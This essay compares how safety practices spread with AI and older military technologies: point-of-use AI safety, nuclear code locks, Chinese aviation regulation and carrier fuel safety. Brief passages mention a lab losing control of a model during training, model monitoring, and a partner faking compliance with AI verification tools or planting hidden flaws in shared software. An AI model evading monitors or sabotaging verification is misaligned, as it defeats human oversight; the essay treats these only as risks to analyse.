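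### Safety at the point of use

Horowitz, Krepinevich, and Ding and Dafoe explain who uses a technology and who gains power from it, but not who uses it safely. An armed force with plenty of money and a flexible organisation may be very good at using AI and still be careless about whom it harms.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an AI output is harmful usually depends on information the model does not have. A model that helps write an email cannot determine whether the link in it will lead to a shop or to a page that steals passwords, so it could avoid helping fraudsters only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where the harm would occur, such as filters that detect fraudulent emails whether a person or a machine wrote them.

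The same applies to accidents. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool made by the company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to make the diagnosis. The hospitals were the ones in a position to discover this.

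*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system for a particular use, such as a self-driving car for certain roads and speed limits. AI laboratories more often test a model's general behaviour before anyone has decided where to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that developers should intervene at whichever level works best, which is sometimes the model. His reply is persuasive for capabilities that are dangerous almost regardless of who uses them. If a developer keeps a model from learning a skill, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking, nobody can misuse that skill, but defenders can't use it either.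 *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that safeguards in the model are necessary but not sufficient, and calls for incident reports to record who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

Much depends on whether adopters have reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor think they often do, because unsafe products fail in the market, and that regulation can deal with the other cases. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and took the lead, while Cruise, a more aggressive competitor, lost its licence. But they also describe social media companies that arguably neglected safety and faced little pressure to change, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

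Their essay also predicts that organisations will be slow to adopt AI where mistakes have serious consequences. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. Military practice gives that critique some support. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a new board can waive some of the department's own requirements, including those on testing. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so the Pentagon's haste does not refute them. But their reasons for expecting adopters to be careful cannot be assumed to apply to armed forces either.

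### From use to harm

The second view's conclusion about safety also depends on the assumption that if adopters account for most AI use, their practices determine most of the harm. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter.

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that the originator accounts for 10% of the use of some capability and adopters for the other 90%, and that every use carries the same risk. The originator has a practice that prevents 80% of harm where an organisation keeps it fully. Adopters keep only a fifth of it, so among them it prevents 16%. The share of the original harm that remains is:

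**remaining harm = s × (1 − e) + (1 − s) × (1 − k × e)**

Here *s* is the originator's share of use, *e* is the share of harm that the practice prevents when fully kept, and *k* is the proportion of the practice that adopters keep. With these numbers, about 78% of the original harm remains. The originator's own use accounts for 2 percentage points of that, and the adopters' use accounts for almost 76.

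| Case | Harm prevented where fully kept | Proportion adopters keep | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 20% | 78% |
| The originator perfects the practice | 100% | 20% | 72% |
| Adopters keep more of the old practice | 80% | 50% | 56% |

Perfecting the practice removes less than 6 percentage points of the original harm, because adopters keep only 20% of any improvement and the originator's own use is too small to make up the difference. Persuading adopters to keep half of the imperfect version removes nearly 22 percentage points. Raising the share they keep from 20% to about 28% would achieve as much as perfecting the practice.

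The formula treats every use as equally dangerous, which is often wrong. The originator may run a more capable model than anyone else, and that model may do more damage, in which case *s* should be the originator's share of the potential harm. If that share were half, the original practice would leave 52% of the harm instead of 78%, and the originator's own conduct would matter much more. Some harms could also occur before anyone adopts the practice, for instance if a laboratory lost control of a model during training.

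The calculation is most misleading when one catastrophic use matters more than the total. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a single adopter with 1% of all use accounts for half the chance of a disaster and keeps none of the practice. At least half the chance then remains, however careful everyone else is. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A small group can therefore do great harm without showing up in any measure of use. For such risks, whether the least careful capable user has access matters more than how well the average adopter behaves.

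The proportion of a practice that adopters keep may also depend on the practice itself. If the originator makes it stricter, adopters may find it too expensive and keep less of it, which could cancel the improvement.

The formula leaves out the protection that adopters and the rest of society provide for themselves. If an independent defence, such as a better email filter, stopped half of the remaining harm, the 78% in the starting case would fall to 39% without anyone copying the originator. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of protection, which works even against people who would never adopt a laboratory's practices. But thousands of schools, hospitals and small companies may each have to pay for it, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe the American government's record of supporting such work as underwhelming.

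### Where AI models differ from weapons

Adoption-capacity theory grew out of cases such as battleships and nuclear weapons, and AI models differ from these in ways that affect safety. A shipbuilder that had delivered a battleship could perhaps refuse to supply spare parts, but it could not watch every shot or switch off the guns. The provider of a hosted model may be able to monitor every request and cut off access. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a notable advantage of closed models. A single request is difficult to judge, but a provider that can review hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence.

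A hosted model can make *k* high even for an adopter with no interest in safety, because the provider carries out the practice on the adopter's behalf. This works for refusals and monitoring, but much less well for practices that only the adopter can carry out, such as checking an answer before acting on it. Competition also limits the provider's control, since a customer that dislikes one company's restrictions can move to another or download an open-weight model.

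Every additional warship needs steel, a shipyard and a crew, but another copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing to make. An adopter still has to pay for computers to run a large model, but it avoids the cost of training, which was the main financial barrier Horowitz foresaw. Copies of a frontier model are therefore cheap to adopt, and under adoption-capacity theory, organisational capacity should then separate successful adopters from the rest. But a lack of organisational capacity does little to stop a small group that wants to use a model once for an attack.

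Outsiders also find AI harder to observe. Horowitz noted that a country can see a rival building an aircraft carrier but can't measure the rival's progress in AI as easily, and may therefore assume the worst. An adopter that assumes the worst about its rivals has a reason to hurry, and outsiders will find it just as hard to see which safeguards it has dropped.

Finally, a model may be out of date within months, unlike a warship, which may serve for decades. An adopter that wants the newest hosted model must keep returning to the originator, which can attach conditions each time. But a deadline like the Pentagon's 30 days leaves the adopter little time to test each new model before using it.

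## The view that practices need a channel of their own

People who hold the third view think adopters often have the money, the organisation and even the wish to use a dangerous technology carefully, but don't know how. In their view, the safety practices developed around a capability spread only if something passes them on, even though the capability itself spreads because people want it.

The most developed version of this view comes from Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who worked with Allan Dafoe to compare British and Russian military electrification. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Ding asks why the United States shared technology for preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions with some countries and withheld it from others.

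### Code locks and flight sensors

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, which the national leadership releases only when it has decided to use the weapon. A thief or a rebellious officer should therefore be unable to use it. The first American versions, from the early 1960s, worked much like combination locks. Later ones are built deep into the weapon's circuits, where an intruder would have trouble bypassing them, and can disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses.

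An environmental sensing device guards against accidents by keeping the firing circuit disconnected until it detects the physical conditions of a normal flight, such as the sustained acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a lorry or burns in a crashed bomber doesn't go through those conditions, so the circuit stays disconnected.

Both devices protect the owner as well as everyone else, because no government wants to lose control of its own weapons. If safeguards spread whenever adopters had good reason to want them, these two should have spread easily.

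### What engineers can't put in a manual

According to Ding, how a safeguard spreads depends on how complex it is. To copy a simple device, engineers mostly need the idea. Once competent weapons engineers learn that another country puts code locks on its bombs, they can design their own locks.

A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that experts can't fully write down. The designers of a modern lock know where to place it so that it is hard to bypass but doesn't make the weapon unreliable, and they remember which promising designs failed in tests. Other engineers learn this mostly by working with them and asking questions.

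Such conversations risk exposing military secrets. The right place for a lock depends on how the warhead works, so the helper may reveal its own designs or ways to defeat its own locks. The recipient has to worry that the helper will find weaknesses in its weapons or install a hidden switch. Ding argues that regular contact between engineers helps, because they can pass on know-how in person and learn over time what the other side already knows and what they can safely discuss. An established relationship is therefore necessary for sharing complex safeguards but not simple ones.

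China's civil nuclear industry learned in much the same way. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China was a latecomer to nuclear power and safety and was "eager to learn". In 1981, the United States began helping China build a civilian safety regulator almost from nothing, according to Pan in The Foreign Service Journal. By the late 1980s, Chinese specialists were spending months or sometimes years at the American regulator and national laboratories. They returned home to senior posts and put American safety practices into effect.

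### Four attempts to share nuclear safeguards

Ding compares four periods in which the United States considered sharing safeguards for the weapons themselves.

| Country | Period | Safeguard at issue | Contact between weapons engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Early, simple code locks | Slight | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Modern, complex devices | Recent and limited | Not shared |
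| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Modern, complex devices | Very little | Not shared |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Modern, complex devices | Regular | Shared |

The Soviet transfer took place around the time of the Cuban missile crisis and was partly public. The Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech in December 1962. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain the success much as Ding's theory would. They say both sides gained from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives more credit to earlier contact between American and Soviet experts. If RAND is right, even these simple locks needed some channel between experts to spread.

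It is also uncertain how soon the Soviet Union acted on the idea. Podvig (2025) writes that Soviet forces at first relied on orders and authorisation codes sent down the chain of command, and that devices similar to the American locks came "much later". The Soviet Union had received the idea, but its engineers may have taken years to apply it, or may have developed their own designs independently.

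Russia received practical help as well as an idea. After the Soviet collapse, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other, and a December 1994 agreement allowed them to exchange technology for keeping nuclear warheads safe and secure.

China had an exchange programme too. Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, led it in the 1990s. American scientists taught their Chinese counterparts how to account for and guard nuclear material and how to monitor arms control agreements, but the programme did not cover the locks. It ended in 1999 amid American accusations of Chinese espionage.

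Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one. They helped Pakistan with physical security and training but withheld the locks.

### Whether motives could explain the results

Ding thinks the four outcomes can't be explained by motives such as the United States fearing a rival's accidents more than its strength. The United States helped the Soviet Union, its most dangerous enemy. Sharing failed with China in the 1990s, which was much less hostile, and with Pakistan, which was a partner against al-Qaeda from late 2001. RAND also thinks circumstances tended to favour sharing with China and Pakistan, and blames the failures on a lack of earlier engagement.

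Four cases can't settle the matter. Someone who chose two of the four countries at random would pick the two actual successes one time in six. A scholar who tried three unrelated explanations, each no better than such a guess, would have a 42% chance of finding at least one that fitted all four cases. Ding's explanation combines two factors, complexity and contact, which makes a fit easier still. The argument therefore has to rest on evidence of how officials and engineers reached each decision.

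Other causes could also explain that evidence. American lawyers worried that helping Pakistan would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids assistance to countries it doesn't recognise as nuclear powers. The treaty does recognise Russia and China. Russia also had a large and mature arsenal, so the United States probably risked revealing fewer secrets there, and Russian engineers needed less explanation.

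China is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Pan describes contacts between senior American and Chinese weapons scientists from 1979, and Chinese hosts later showed American laboratory staff nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. Ding can reply that contact specifically about weapon safety was recent. But nobody has said in advance how much contact the theory requires, and an analyst who decides afterwards can make it fit any outcome. Adoption-capacity theory has the same problem with organisational capacity.

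Motives and contact are also hard to separate. The United States paid for exchanges with Russian laboratories because it feared what might happen to Russian weapons. A strong motive can create the contact that later makes a transfer possible. But this takes time, which is the strongest part of Ding's argument. A government that discovers an urgent need to share a complex safeguard will be too late if its engineers have never met the other side's.

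### How Chinese airlines became safe

Civil aviation allows a better test, because crashes are public and China had contact with foreign experts for decades. In the early 1990s, Chinese airlines had one of the worst safety reputations in the world. Seven crashes killed more than 500 people in the two years before July 1994, when the regulator announced a crackdown. Lewis reported in the trade magazine *Flight International* that there was one accident, with 35 deaths, in the next three years. By the late 2000s, Chinese airlines had lower fatal-accident rates than European or US airlines, according to Fuller's *China's Air Safety Overhaul*.

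Foreign help began long before the results. *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (Kraus, 2010), an official history by the historian of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces it to 1982, when a Chinese delegation took a five-week course in how the FAA judges whether aircraft are fit to fly. The two regulators signed a cooperation agreement in 1986, and the FAA opened a Beijing office in 1993. Meanwhile, China turned its aviation authority, which had run the airlines itself, into a regulator modelled on the FAA.

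From the mid-1990s, Boeing, Airbus and the FAA trained Chinese pilots and air traffic controllers for free and helped rewrite China's aviation rules. They did so out of self-interest, since the manufacturers expected crashes to hold back sales and the FAA was responsible for the safety of foreign airlines flying to America. The FAA could also bar unsafe airlines from landing there, which gave the Chinese authorities a reason to take its advice. Conditions attached to arms sales can give buyers a similar reason to cooperate.

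Fuller and Lewis disagree about when safety improved. Lewis, writing three years after the crackdown, already saw a turnaround. Fuller says that crash rates stayed high in the late 1990s and dates the lasting change to 2002. Fuller's longer view is more convincing, because regulators usually announce a crackdown after an unusually bad spell, and the following years would probably look better anyway. In 1997 a joint American and Chinese review found that the regulator met international standards for safety oversight but would need more resources to keep up with the industry's growth.

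In 2002 China's leaders put Yang Yuanyuan in charge of the regulator, with safety targets to meet and the power to close airlines and dismiss officials. Yang sent airline officials, air traffic managers and regulators to learn from their American and European counterparts, admitted foreign investigators to crash sites, and let an international airline association audit Chinese carriers and publish the results. In 2004 ten American companies joined a cooperation programme with the two governments, and by 2010 there were 42. FAA staff in China later observed certification tests of a Chinese regional jet and trained their counterparts on the job, which is how engineers usually pass on tacit knowledge.

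Foreign experts had thus been advising China for about twenty years before an official with enough power made full use of what they taught. The theory therefore also needs to account for enforcement, because contact with foreign experts supplied the knowledge but could not make airlines follow the rules.

The improvement has lasted despite rapid growth. Chinese traffic had been growing at twice the world average when the Flight Safety Foundation's *Civil Aviation Administration of China Recognized for Safety Efforts* (2009) announced an award for the regulator. A Chinese official told the state newspaper Global Times that in 2024 China scored 90.19%, its best result so far, in the United Nations aviation agency's audit of safety oversight. The audit measures how well a country supervises aviation, not how often its aircraft crash.

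Chinese regulators also changed what they copied. American pilots and technicians report mistakes partly because the system protects them when they do. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funded his research, Ding said that people in China feared punishment for reporting, so the authorities punished those who kept silent. By his account, reporting in China became equally rigorous, which suggests that a practice can keep its effect without the method its inventors thought essential.

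Channels can also close for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2008 the American government began requiring countries that received FAA help to cover any legal claims arising from it. China's regulator was slow to agree, and in July 2009 the FAA cancelled a training course. Kraus writes that almost 25 years of cooperation seemed at risk. The two sides signed a first agreement with acceptable wording in May 2010, after several rounds of talks and a presidential summit.

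Contact over nuclear security has fared worse. The United States sharply restricted civil nuclear exports to China in 2018, citing technology theft and possible military use. The two countries had jointly opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016, which still stands, but official engagement has broken down. Experts met there unofficially in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit.

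### Help that makes a rival bolder or stronger

Safety assistance can increase risk. RAND compares it to giving another driver "seatbelts and brakes", which may encourage the driver to go faster. American officials feared that if Pakistan trusted the locks on its nuclear weapons, it might keep the weapons closer to launch readiness, which could raise the total risk.

Whether it would go up depends on the size of the reaction. Suppose that a lock removes a share *e* of the risk from each weapon on alert. The total risk from accidents and unauthorised use then falls unless the recipient multiplies the number of weapons on alert by at least:

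**break-even multiple = 1 / (1 − e)**

If a lock removed 80% of the risk, the recipient would have to put five times as many weapons on alert to cancel the benefit, or twice as many if the lock removed half. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out deliberate use, which may become more likely when weapons are ready to fire. It also assumes that the recipient would not have changed without the lock. Political scientists, most famously Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, disagree about how carefully new nuclear powers behave.

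The same worry applies to AI, since an armed force might connect a somewhat safer but still unreliable model to systems it would otherwise have kept separate. The fivefold margin is less reassuring here, because an organisation can expand its use of software much more easily than its stock of missiles.

Safety research can also help a rival build better systems. RAND gives several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, can instil Chinese Communist Party ideology as well as caution. A test of whether a model can attack computer networks can also serve as material for training it to do so. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has occasionally led to more efficient designs, and these would be useful to Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

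One reply is that China's researchers will find most of these things anyway. RAND accepts this in part but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. A second reply is that the helper can learn too, as happened with nuclear weapons. According to Pan, American visitors to China's test site gathered details of its tunnels and geology that later let the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. An exchange that leaks information both ways may still be worthwhile, but each government has to judge that without knowing exactly what it has given away.

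### Danzig's case for helping opponents

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, makes the general argument for taking such risks. Danzig points out that military superiority deters attacks but not accidents. New technology also spreads soon after its invention, often to countries whose safety standards are probably less ambitious and less well funded than America's. Accidents there involving pathogens, computer viruses or AI systems can affect other countries. Danzig concludes that the United States must help its opponents keep control of what they build, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties.

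A strength of the argument is that it doesn't depend on goodwill between rivals. Its assumption about other countries' standards is weaker. Ding began his research on China because its safety record in aviation and nuclear power was much better than he and others had expected, and the FAA once recommended China to India as a model. In AI, the Pentagon's rush to adopt new models within 30 days suggests that the originator's own country may need some of the same help.

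### What rivals could share about AI

Danzig's list gives little guidance on which AI practices rivals could safely discuss. Bucknall and colleagues address that question by considering four dangers. Cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They assess four areas of work for these dangers and find cooperation easier in two of them.

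The first is verification, which means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Verification methods reveal little about how to build a better model. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and a partner could try to design the tools so that it can fake compliance, so the paper suggests developing them in public and paying people to find flaws. The second is writing shared protocols, such as safety frameworks or standards for reporting incidents, which mostly involves writing down what the partners all know already.

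Cooperation on shared infrastructure and joint testing is harder. Computing power lent for safety research can be used for other purposes, and tests of whether a model can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons can involve secret information. Bucknall and colleagues don't weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a harder area may still be the better choice.

Read alongside Ding, their ranking implies that protocols are easy for rivals to share largely because they contain so little tacit knowledge. But the practices that depend most on working together, such as testing, are among those that governments have most reason to keep separate from their rivals'.

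Some AI practices resemble a seatbelt, which any carmaker can copy after seeing one. Others resemble a modern code lock.

| AI practice | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Seatbelt | Anyone can read and imitate the existing ones |
| Usage policy | Seatbelt | The rules are public and short |
| Staged release | Seatbelt | The idea is simple, though waiting costs money |
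| Incident reporting | Seatbelt, with difficulties | The form is easy to copy, but staff must dare to fill it in |
| Trained refusals | Between the two | The basic method is public, but making refusals hard to defeat takes skill |
| Monitoring | Complex lock | Detectors need fitting to each model, and somebody must interpret their alarms |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Complex lock | Poor testers can miss an ability that the model has |
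| Security of weights | Complex lock | The details that matter most are the ones a defender keeps secret |

This helps to explain why frontier safety frameworks spread to a dozen companies within about two years but varied so much in quality. A company can copy a framework from a website, but doing so doesn't give it the judgement of a team that has spent years trying to elicit models' capabilities.

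AI safety practices can spread more easily than nuclear safety practices in one respect, because engineers can put part of their know-how into software and give it away. Nobody could have shared a modern warhead lock with China this way. Britain's AI Security Institute has published a testing platform called Inspect, a Singaporean foundation has published another, and an international network of government institutes used both in a joint trial. But a tester who downloads Inspect still has to choose the right questions and judge whether a low score means that the model is safe or that the test was bad.

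Contact between American and Chinese AI researchers is also much wider than it ever was between weapons engineers. They write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American authors on AI safety. The two governments have done less. American and Chinese officials held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Keeping that agreement requires no exchange of technology, though neither side can easily check that the other is complying.

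RAND wrote in January 2025 that American officials could also learn from how incident reporting had worked in China, where all three existing AI regulations required some form of it.

In nuclear power and aviation, engineers passed on much of their experience through international industry associations. According to Ding, this happened because one company's accident damages the reputation of all the others, which gives careful companies a reason to help the weakest. Members compare incidents and safety data in private, because operators of badly run plants won't submit figures that the public may see. Nuclear operators set up their association only after Chernobyl. Leading AI developers have a similar association, the Frontier Model Forum, but most organisations that adopt their models are not members.

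## Carrier aviation and practices that protect the user

An organisation may become careful without anyone teaching it. If it suffers the harm from its own accidents, it has a reason to prevent them, and it can learn how from past accidents. This should work best for practices that protect the user, such as a safer way to land an aircraft. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan argued for years about whether organisations learn this way with nuclear weapons, where an accident could do the most harm.

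### Self-interest and what organisations do with it

In Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz expects new nuclear states to take good care of their weapons. He writes that they have "every incentive to do so", because a warhead that hit another country by accident could bring retaliation. He points out that the United States, the Soviet Union and China kept control of their nuclear forces even when those forces were crude and the three countries were most hostile to one another. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he added that every new nuclear nation had behaved "exactly like all of the old ones".

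Sagan agrees that states have this incentive but doubts that it reaches the people who handle the weapons. Those people work in large military organisations, where a commander may care more about promotion or the size of a unit than about a remote risk. After an accident, senior officers often blame the operator, because this clears them of responsibility and costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about near misses, and an organisation can have many accidents and learn little from them.

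Sagan's evidence comes from the United States, which he treats as a hard test for his theory because civilians there had firm control of a professional military. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside permission, and someone altered the evidence before higher authorities could see it. In the same crisis, a radar operator loaded a test tape by mistake, and American air defence headquarters heard that a missile was about to hit Florida. Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures afterwards and repeated many of the risky operations in a 1973 alert.

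He expects newer nuclear states to do worse. Some can't afford good safety devices, and many build their weapons in secret, so few outsiders can question how they handle them. Several also have hostile neighbours only minutes away by missile.

No country has yet had an accidental nuclear explosion, but this is only weak evidence for Waltz. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless country has a 1% chance of such an accident each year and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. The careless country still has an 82% chance of getting through twenty years without an accident, compared with 96% for the careful one. It is therefore hard to tell from a clean record which kind of country it is, and the careless one has no reason to change. Aircraft carriers are a better test of whether organisations learn from accidents, because they have had so many.

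### Britain's invention and its larger adopters

Britain invented the aircraft carrier. A British pilot made the first landing on a moving warship, HMS Furious, in August 1917 and died days later attempting another. HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, entered service in 1918.

By then the Royal Navy no longer owned its aircraft. When Britain created the Royal Air Force in April 1918, the new service took over naval aviation, and for two decades the navy ran the ships while the air force controlled the aircraft and much of the training. The government decided in 1937 to give the navy full control, but the handover wasn't complete until May 1939. The navy went to war that September with about 230 aircraft. The effects of this divided control lasted well into the war. The Fairey Firefly fighter of 1943 still had two seats because of outdated requirements, according to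 a caption from the Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's historical office.

The two larger adopters, the United States and Japan, first learned from Britain. A British naval architect, Stanley Goodall, worked with American warship designers during the First World War. Japan received much more direct help. In 1921 William Forbes-Sempill, a former naval airman, took about thirty British instructors to Japan on a nominally civilian mission. They taught Japanese pilots to land on decks and drop torpedoes, and brought plans of British carriers. Japan's first carrier, Hosho, entered service in December 1922, and a British pilot working for Mitsubishi made the first landing on it. The mission left soon afterwards, and Britain's alliance with Japan ended in 1923.

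The navies that adopted carriers then developed them in different ways. Daniels's *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation* describes how American officers tried out carriers in war games, tested the results in large exercises at sea and criticised what had gone wrong. Admiral William Moffett, who led American naval aviation, made sure airmen could rise to command carriers and fleets. Daniels thinks the Japanese navy failed to develop such officers and missed the carrier's value. That is too harsh, since Japan sent six carriers together against Pearl Harbor in 1941, before any other navy had attacked on that scale. But American industry soon outbuilt every other country's, completing seventeen large carriers of the Essex class alone before the war ended. It also supplied most of the small escort carriers that Britain used to protect convoys and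 support landings. The Royal Navy had thirty escort carriers in service on D-Day, according to Defence-in-Depth's *British naval aviation in World War II* (2017).

These numbers fit adoption-capacity theory well. They don't reveal which navy was the most careful.

### Petrol on board

All three navies had to store large amounts of petrol inside their warships, because the aircraft of the time ran on it. Petrol vapour is heavier than air, so it collects in the lower parts of a ship, where a spark can ignite it a long way from the leak. Safe practice covered the tanks, the pipes, the ventilation and what the crew did after a hit.

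The British were the most cautious. The Royal Navy had lost a seaplane carrier, Ben-my-Chree, to a petrol fire in 1917. The navy's later carriers held petrol in cylinders separate from the ship's structure, so a blow to the hull was less likely to crack them. Designers treated the hangar almost like an ammunition store, with air locks at the entrances, fireproof curtains and sprinklers. This protection took up space, and HMS Illustrious carried only about a quarter as much aviation fuel as an Essex-class ship.

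| Navy | Petrol tanks | Hangar | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | Cylinders separate from the hull | Closed, with air locks and fire curtains | Little fuel, so less flying |
| American | Part of the hull; seawater replaced the petrol as the crew used it | Open at the sides, so vapour could escape | A torpedo's shock could crack the tanks |
| Japanese | Part of the hull | Closed | A cracked tank could fill the ship with vapour |

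On American carriers, seawater flowed into the petrol tanks as petrol flowed out, so the tanks stayed full and vapour had no room to form above the fuel. This design did not protect against leaks. On 8 May 1942, in the Battle of the Coral Sea, Japanese torpedoes and bombs hit USS Lexington. Her crew put out the fires, and aircraft were soon landing again. But the shock had cracked her petrol tanks, and vapour was spreading through the lower decks. It exploded nearly an hour and a half after the attack, and more explosions followed until the crew had to abandon the ship. Historians generally agree that the tanks leaked, but what ignited the vapour is less certain. The usual explanation is an electric generator that the crew had left running.

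A month later, before Japanese aircraft attacked USS Yorktown at Midway, her crew drained her fuel pipes and filled them with carbon dioxide, which cannot burn. She eventually sank from torpedo hits, not from a petrol explosion. The US Navy later made inert gas a standard protection on its carriers.

Japan suffered a very similar loss two years after Lexington. On 19 June 1944 an American submarine hit the new carrier Taiho with a single torpedo. The damage looked minor, and she continued to launch aircraft. Petrol from a cracked tank gathered in the well of the forward lift, in a closed hangar. The crew turned up the ventilation to clear the fumes, but this spread them through the ship. She blew up about six hours after the hit, and most of her crew died. Accounts differ on how far the inexperience of her damage-control officers was to blame, and on whether the vapour came only from the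 aviation petrol or also from her boiler fuel, an unrefined Borneo oil that gave off flammable gas.

The Japanese navy could hardly have learned from the loss of Lexington, because the Americans did not publish how the ship had sunk and Japanese airmen thought they had sunk a different one. But Japan had lost four carriers to fire at Midway. Its navy improved firefighting afterwards while hiding the scale of the defeat from the public and much of the government, largely as Sagan's theory would predict. Japanese yards packed concrete around the petrol tanks of the remaining carriers only after Taiho was lost, when Japan had few trained pilots left to fly from them.

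### The quarrel over HMS Dasher

Britain and the United States disagreed about petrol, although they were allies with every reason to share what they knew about it. HMS Dasher was an American merchant ship converted into an escort carrier, according to the Royal Navy's *Relatives of tragic carrier crew can claim medal for wartime mission* (2026). On 27 March 1943 she exploded and sank off the west coast of Scotland, killing 379 men. According to most accounts, no enemy was involved. In an answer recorded in the UK Parliament's *HMS Dasher*, a British minister attributed the loss to an explosion in her aviation fuel system.

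Nobody established for certain what lit the petrol. Some naval historians suspect a cigarette. According to Scottish History, a court of inquiry blamed "a defect which could not have been detected". The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, called the safeguards in these American-built ships "by our standards, practically non-existent". The Americans replied that British officers had no experience of handling petrol in bulk.

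Both sides may have been right. The Royal Navy's own carriers had protected their crews through design, but a ship with fewer built-in safeguards depends more on what its crew does. British sailors received the American ship without the habits that made it tolerably safe. The Admiralty accepted part of this criticism, since after the sinking it warned crews that bulk petrol was a particular danger on ships of this type.

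The Royal Navy also rebuilt the fuel systems of its American-built escort carriers, which cut the amount of aviation fuel they could carry by about half. The US Navy reduced the fuel capacity of its own escort carriers by less, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted in the online discussion *April 1942 Alternate Indian Ocean*, though that is weak evidence.

The two navies were in contact, but they made different choices because their priorities differed. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Robin* describes how, around the turn of 1943, an American yard spent a month fitting radios and radar to the British carrier Victorious so that she could join the US Pacific Fleet. The Americans wanted many carriers quickly and needed fuel for long operations in the Pacific, while British escort carriers mostly worked closer to home.

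Bombs were another danger in these ships. In November 1942 a torpedo apparently set off the bombs in HMS Avenger, another American-built escort carrier, and killed nearly everyone on board. Britain's loss did not prevent its close ally, the United States, from losing USS Liscome Bay in much the same way a year later. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Liscome Bay CVE56 War Damage Report No 45* concluded that fragments from a torpedo explosion had detonated the aircraft bombs in her hold.

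After the war, the Royal Navy needed far more fuel than its separate cylinders could hold, so it adopted the American system of displacing petrol with seawater, with the inner tanks surrounded by an outer one and an empty safety space. It gave up some of the protection of its original, stricter practice to get more flying, but it also improved on the arrangement that failed in Lexington. Jet engines later reduced the problem for everyone, because they could run on a kind of paraffin that is much harder to ignite than petrol.

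### Three British inventions for the jet age

Jets made landing on a carrier much more dangerous. Pilots landed heading towards the front of the ship, where the crew parked other aircraft behind a barrier. To stop, an aircraft had to use a hook under its tail to catch one of several wires stretched across the deck. If it missed them all, it hit the barrier or the parked aircraft. Jets came in faster than propeller aircraft, and early jet engines responded slowly, so a pilot who was about to miss the wires could rarely climb away.

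In 1951 a British officer, Dennis Cambell, and an engineer, Lewis Boddington, proposed turning the landing strip a few degrees to the left. A pilot who missed the wires would then have clear deck ahead and could take off and try again. The British and US navies tested the idea in 1952 by painting angled lines on existing decks. That December, the US Navy finished the first real angled deck, on USS Antietam, before Britain had one of its own.

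Another British officer, Nicholas Goodhart, invented the mirror landing sight. Until then, an officer on the deck had guided each pilot by waving paddles, but a jet pilot had only seconds to see the signals and react. Goodhart's mirror reflected a bright light between two rows of fixed lights. If the reflection appeared above these rows, the pilot was too high, and if it appeared below them, too low. The US Navy began using the mirror in 1955 and later replaced it with a set of lenses.

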